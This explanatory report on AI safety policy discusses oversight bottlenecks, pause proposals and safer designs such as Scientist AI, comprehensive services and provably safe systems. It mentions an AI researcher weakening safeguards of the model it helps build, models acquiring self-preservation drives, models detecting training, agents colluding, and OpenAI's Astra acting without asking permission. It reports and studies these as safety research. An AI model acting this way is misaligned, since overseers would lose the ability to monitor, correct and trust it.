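Human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company could remove the bottleneck by having AI check AI's work, but copies of the same model may miss the same faults. A misaligned AI doing research could also weaken the safeguards of the model it was helping to build. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman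 AI researcher in time.

Faster research would probably increase risk unless developers spent much of the time it saved on testing. For example, a developer could have AI agents prepare ten candidate designs and then take as long as before to test the one it chose.

### Proposals to slow the pace

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a verifiable global way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these and says it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's.

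The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. Others think Amodei should ask for more. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They warn that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

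Slowing down delays benefits as well as risks. If research moves twice as fast as before, a six-month pause postpones what used to be a year's worth of progress, including any new medicines or safety tools that depend on it. But it also gives researchers six months to run tests that can't be sped up. The case for a pause is therefore strongest just before a change that would make existing tests much less informative, such as latent reasoning or weights that keep changing after release.

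A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, so under a shared limit, each company would need to know whether the others were complying. That would be hard to establish. METR's researchers changed their view of the possible bottlenecks several times during their 11 weeks with Anthropic, and people who have only the public report know far less. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could feasibly publish, including how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

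## Could developers choose safer designs, and would they?

Developers could use some safer designs now, but none of them does everything a frontier agent can do. Three proposals would build safety into how a system works: a predictor with no goals of its own, a collection of limited services, and a system that must prove its actions are safe. Each would probably require a developer to give up speed, money or performance, while much of the benefit would go to other people, so companies are unlikely to adopt them widely unless customers, insurers or governments give them a reason to.

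### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks current training methods are themselves the problem. In his view, a model that imitates people can pick up drives such as self-preservation, and rewards for results can add goals that nobody intended. His alternative, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no preference about what happens next. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work.

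1. Software rewrites the training data to separate claims from facts. If a supplier's email states that the shop owner approved an invoice, the record becomes "the supplier wrote that the owner approved the invoice". Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability of one statement given others. In training, it has to consider "the owner approved the invoice" as one possible explanation of the email. Another might be that the supplier is lying.
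3. For harder questions, an Explainer proposes intermediate statements, much like the steps in a sketch of a proof. The Predictor judges how likely each one is and averages over several explanations, which people can read.
4. Ordinary code, the scaffold, decides what to ask and what to do with the answers. A guardrail withholds any answer whose release would raise the estimated odds of harm too far.

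Suppose the Predictor estimates a 0.1 per cent chance of some harm if the system withholds an answer and a 1 per cent chance if it releases the answer. Releasing the answer raises the odds of harm about tenfold, which increases their natural logarithm by 2.3. If the limit is 1, which allows the odds to rise about 2.7-fold, the guardrail blocks the answer.

The Predictor should also be cautious when the evidence is unclear. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which set out the original proposal, explains that the system would weight each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is:

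*P*(theory | data) ∝ *P*(data | theory) × *P*(theory)

Suppose two theories have equal weight. One predicts that an action is harmless, and the other gives it a 20 per cent chance of injuring someone. A system that settled on the first theory would report no risk, whereas Scientist AI would report 10 per cent. LeCun's guardrail costs have the weakness that they rely on the world model's estimate of harm. Averaging the theories' predictions would reduce this weakness, but only if at least one plausible theory predicts the harm.

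### The case that training won't create hidden aims

The most important rule is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers. If a system were rewarded for its long-term accuracy, it might learn to make the world more predictable. So the Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers must not choose between versions based on how accurate their predictions were in use.

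Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Randomly initialised Predictors can be grouped by the size of their training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

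They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards this coordination. But nobody has measured either number for a real system, and *C* could be large if the features that make a network predict well also make it dangerous. The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or several Predictors working together.

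### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea. It started with about $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff and hadn't settled on a product (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that customers could attach to existing models. The same month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and test parts of the system.

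In late November, LawZero's research page listed papers but no released model. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. One of the listed papers reports that open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers disturb their internal numbers. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained.

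The safety case describes a system that doesn't fully exist. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software for separating claims from facts must do, but they don't provide a finished algorithm. In the short term, LawZero plans to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail, which wouldn't have the full benefits of the new training method.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone could write a simple program that turns a good predictor into an agent. The program would prompt the predictor for what a skilled agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, add the result to the next prompt and repeat. The whole system would then have a goal even though the predictor still had none.

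*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this, and proposes that a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer for danger. This could work well for a company that wants a safe agent, because the goal would be in code that an engineer can read. But anyone with the weights could remove the check, so the proposal protects much more against accidental loss of control than against misuse.

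A predictor can also influence events through its answers. Suppose that if it published a 90 per cent chance that a bank would fail, enough customers would withdraw their money to make that the true chance. If it published 5 per cent, customers would stay calm and the chance would be 5 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate once published. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice between them to the scaffold, under written rules. Someone would still have to write those rules, but people could audit them and see how the choice was made.

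### Many services instead of one agent

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could become generally capable without any general agent. In his proposal, which he called comprehensive AI services, many systems would each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. Some would develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover nearly everything people wanted done. No single system would need long-term goals or control over the others.

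Today's agents resemble this in some respects.

| | Drexler's services | A typical coding agent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the work | Many specialised systems | One general model, often with copies of itself |
| Length of a task | Limited in advance | Until the agent finishes or reaches a limit |
| What chooses the next step | People or a coordinating service | Mostly the model |
| What checks the work | Separate systems | Classifiers, monitors and sometimes the same model |

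The safeguards around the model are fairly close to what Drexler had in mind, but the model itself is not, because the same weights plan the job, write the code and often review it. Developers have found it easier to train one model that does many things than to build and connect hundreds of specialised ones. Specialised systems still do well when the task changes little, as in driving.

The main difficulty is that people have a reason to join services together. If a job takes 50 steps and a person spends five minutes passing each result to the next service, this adds more than four hours. A short program could pass the results along in seconds, but if it also chose the next step, the combined system would be an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also warns that narrow agents might collude.

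Drexler replies that joining services doesn't by itself give them a common goal. A developer can decide which services exchange information, limit each one's resources and have dissimilar systems check the results. These precautions are useful, but they depend on the developer controlling every connection, which OpenAI failed to do before the July attack on Hugging Face.

### A small proof of safety

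Drexler later proposed separating the parts of a system that state the goal, solve the problem and check the solution. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) credits that idea as a forerunner of its own approach. A guaranteed safe system has a mathematical model of the world and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects of the AI's actions. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or calculates a limit on the chance that it won't.

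Suppose the shop owner lets her agent pay bills, but wants to keep enough money in the account for wages.

1. The world model starts the day with $10,000 in the account. The agent can make up to ten payments of at most $500 each, and no other money goes out.
2. The specification requires the balance to stay at or above $4,000.
3. The verifier calculates the worst case: 10,000 − (10 × 500) = $5,000. This is above $4,000, so the agent meets the specification.

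If the agent makes ten payments in whole dollars, there are about 10²⁷ possible sequences. Testing could not cover them all, but the proof does. The proof also holds however the agent reasons, even if the agent is trying to empty the account.

The proof doesn't cover a tax bill that the bank pays automatically, because the model has no other withdrawals. It also doesn't cover a fault in the payment software that allows a 20th payment. Both are errors in the world model. The specification also has an error, because it restricts only the balance, so the agent could send all $5,000 to a fraudster without breaking the rule.

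Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the shop's model has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong each day, the guarantee is 97 per cent for a month but only 69 per cent for a year. The formula does not account for a bad specification.

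### When the real world is hard to specify

"Harm" is harder to define than a bank balance. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must ensure no harm comes to people. A formal rule for that would have to cover hot tea, loose rugs and the wrong medicine, as well as cases where people disagree about whether anyone was harmed. In *R²AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that formal guarantees and Scientist AI both struggle in open-ended settings, where nobody can foresee every danger. They want systems to keep improving their defences through simulated attacks and real use. But each update would have to stay within a verified safety margin, so someone would still have to specify what counts as safe.

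Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model lets other people examine those assumptions. They also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so an accurate enough model must be possible. The first reply is more convincing than the second, because a model good enough for an attacker to find one plan that works may not be good enough for a guarantee, which has to cover every way that harm could happen.

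The approach looks much more practical for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and using AI to translate software into a safer programming language, with a proof that the new version behaves the same way as the old one. These tasks still need accurate specifications, but nobody has to define harm in general.

### Do tools lose to agents?

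The writer Gwern Branwen argued in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that safer, more passive systems would lose to systems that act on their own. A tool AI gives answers and leaves a person to act on them. Having a person read and approve each answer slows the system down, so a company that lets its AI act alone can do more work for less money.

Branwen's second argument is that agents also become more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to think about each part of a problem should learn more from the same computation than one that processes whatever it receives. He therefore expected even the makers of tools to end up training agents.

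The market since 2024 mostly supports his view. Developers made the kind of choice he described when they used reinforcement learning to train frontier models to reason through problems, and the models improved greatly. The time that agents at Anthropic spend waiting for people also shows the economic pressure. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's view that leading companies prefer agents because they expect agents to bring quick profits and lower costs.

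But customers have wanted limits on autonomy. Most commercial agents still ask for permission in some cases, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it sometimes carried on without asking. The two designs also haven't competed on equal terms, since no company has spent as much on a goal-free predictor as the largest developers have spent on agents.

Scientist AI could also succeed without beating agents, because a company that buys an agent might buy Scientist AI as a guardrail for it if the guardrail prevents enough damage to justify its price. According to TRT World, Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it checks. LawZero would therefore need training resources on the scale of the frontier companies', which is a serious obstacle for an organisation that depends on donations.

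### What would make a developer pay for safety?

A developer who chooses a safer design may give up performance, time or money. LawZero claims in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of predictions, but customers pay for finished work. If a guardrail used as much computation to check each action as the system used to choose it, the computing bill would double.

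Guaranteed safe AI might become cheaper with use. Suppose a specification and its verifier cost $10 million to develop, and checking each new model costs $100,000. The first model would cost $10.1 million, but the average over 50 models would be $300,000. The first developer would have to pay before anyone else benefited, which is a good argument for public funding.

Four kinds of pressure could make a developer accept the remaining cost.

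| Pressure | How it favours a safer design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Developers pay for the harm they cause | Victims may struggle to prove the cause, and a company can't pay more than it has |
| Procurement | A large customer buys only systems that meet its terms | Developers can sell to other customers |
| Shared industry norms | Competitors all accept the same cost | A company can break the norm to gain an advantage |
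| Regulation | Every developer in the market has to comply | A rule can favour the wrong design or fail to reach foreign rivals |

Suppose a safer design costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. It prevents $80 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth having. But if victims could recover only $2 billion from the developer in court, the design would save the developer an expected $16 million a year, and a developer that cared only about profit would reject it.

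Insurance can strengthen liability, because an insurer can refuse cover or charge more for a riskier system. Patriquin reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI. This reluctance gives businesses a reason to buy guardrails, but insurers would need evidence that the guardrails work before offering better terms.

Procurement puts the most pressure on developers when the customer is large and knows what to ask for. Canada's government has said it intends to collaborate with LawZero, and it could go further by requiring an independent guardrail on the agents it buys. Employees can also put pressure on a developer by refusing to work there, as Bengio (2026) urged in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

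A shared norm helps when each company would make a sacrifice if its rivals did too. If the report about Astra's recurrent depth is right, OpenAI might have decided differently had every developer agreed to limit hidden computation. Compliance with such an agreement would be easier to check if developers disclosed how their models' architectures affect monitorability.

### How American railways adopted a safer coupler

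In the 19th century, American railway workers had to stand between moving cars to join them with a metal link and pin. Many lost fingers or were crushed. Eli Janney patented a coupler in 1873 that locked automatically when two cars met, but railways were slow to adopt it. It cost money to fit, and because railways exchanged cars, a company gained little until the others had compatible couplers.

Liability put little pressure on the railways, since courts often held that workers had accepted the dangers of the job. An industry association adopted Janney's type of coupler as a standard in the late 1880s, which solved the compatibility problem but didn't require anyone to install it. Congress did that with the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which also stopped railways from arguing that a worker hurt by a car without the required equipment had accepted the risk.

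The railways had several years to comply with the law, and the deadline was later extended to 1900. Coupling accidents fell from nearly 11,000 in 1892 to just over 2,000 in 1902, even though the workforce grew. The railways adopted the safer design because the industry had agreed on a standard before the law made it compulsory.

The coupler was much easier to regulate than an AI system would be. It already worked, an inspector could see whether a car had one, and American railways didn't have to compete with foreign ones for the same traffic. Nobody has built Scientist AI yet, so it would be hard to require by law now. A government could instead require a result, such as a minimum score on independent tests of whether a monitor catches dangerous actions, and let developers choose the cheapest design that achieves it.
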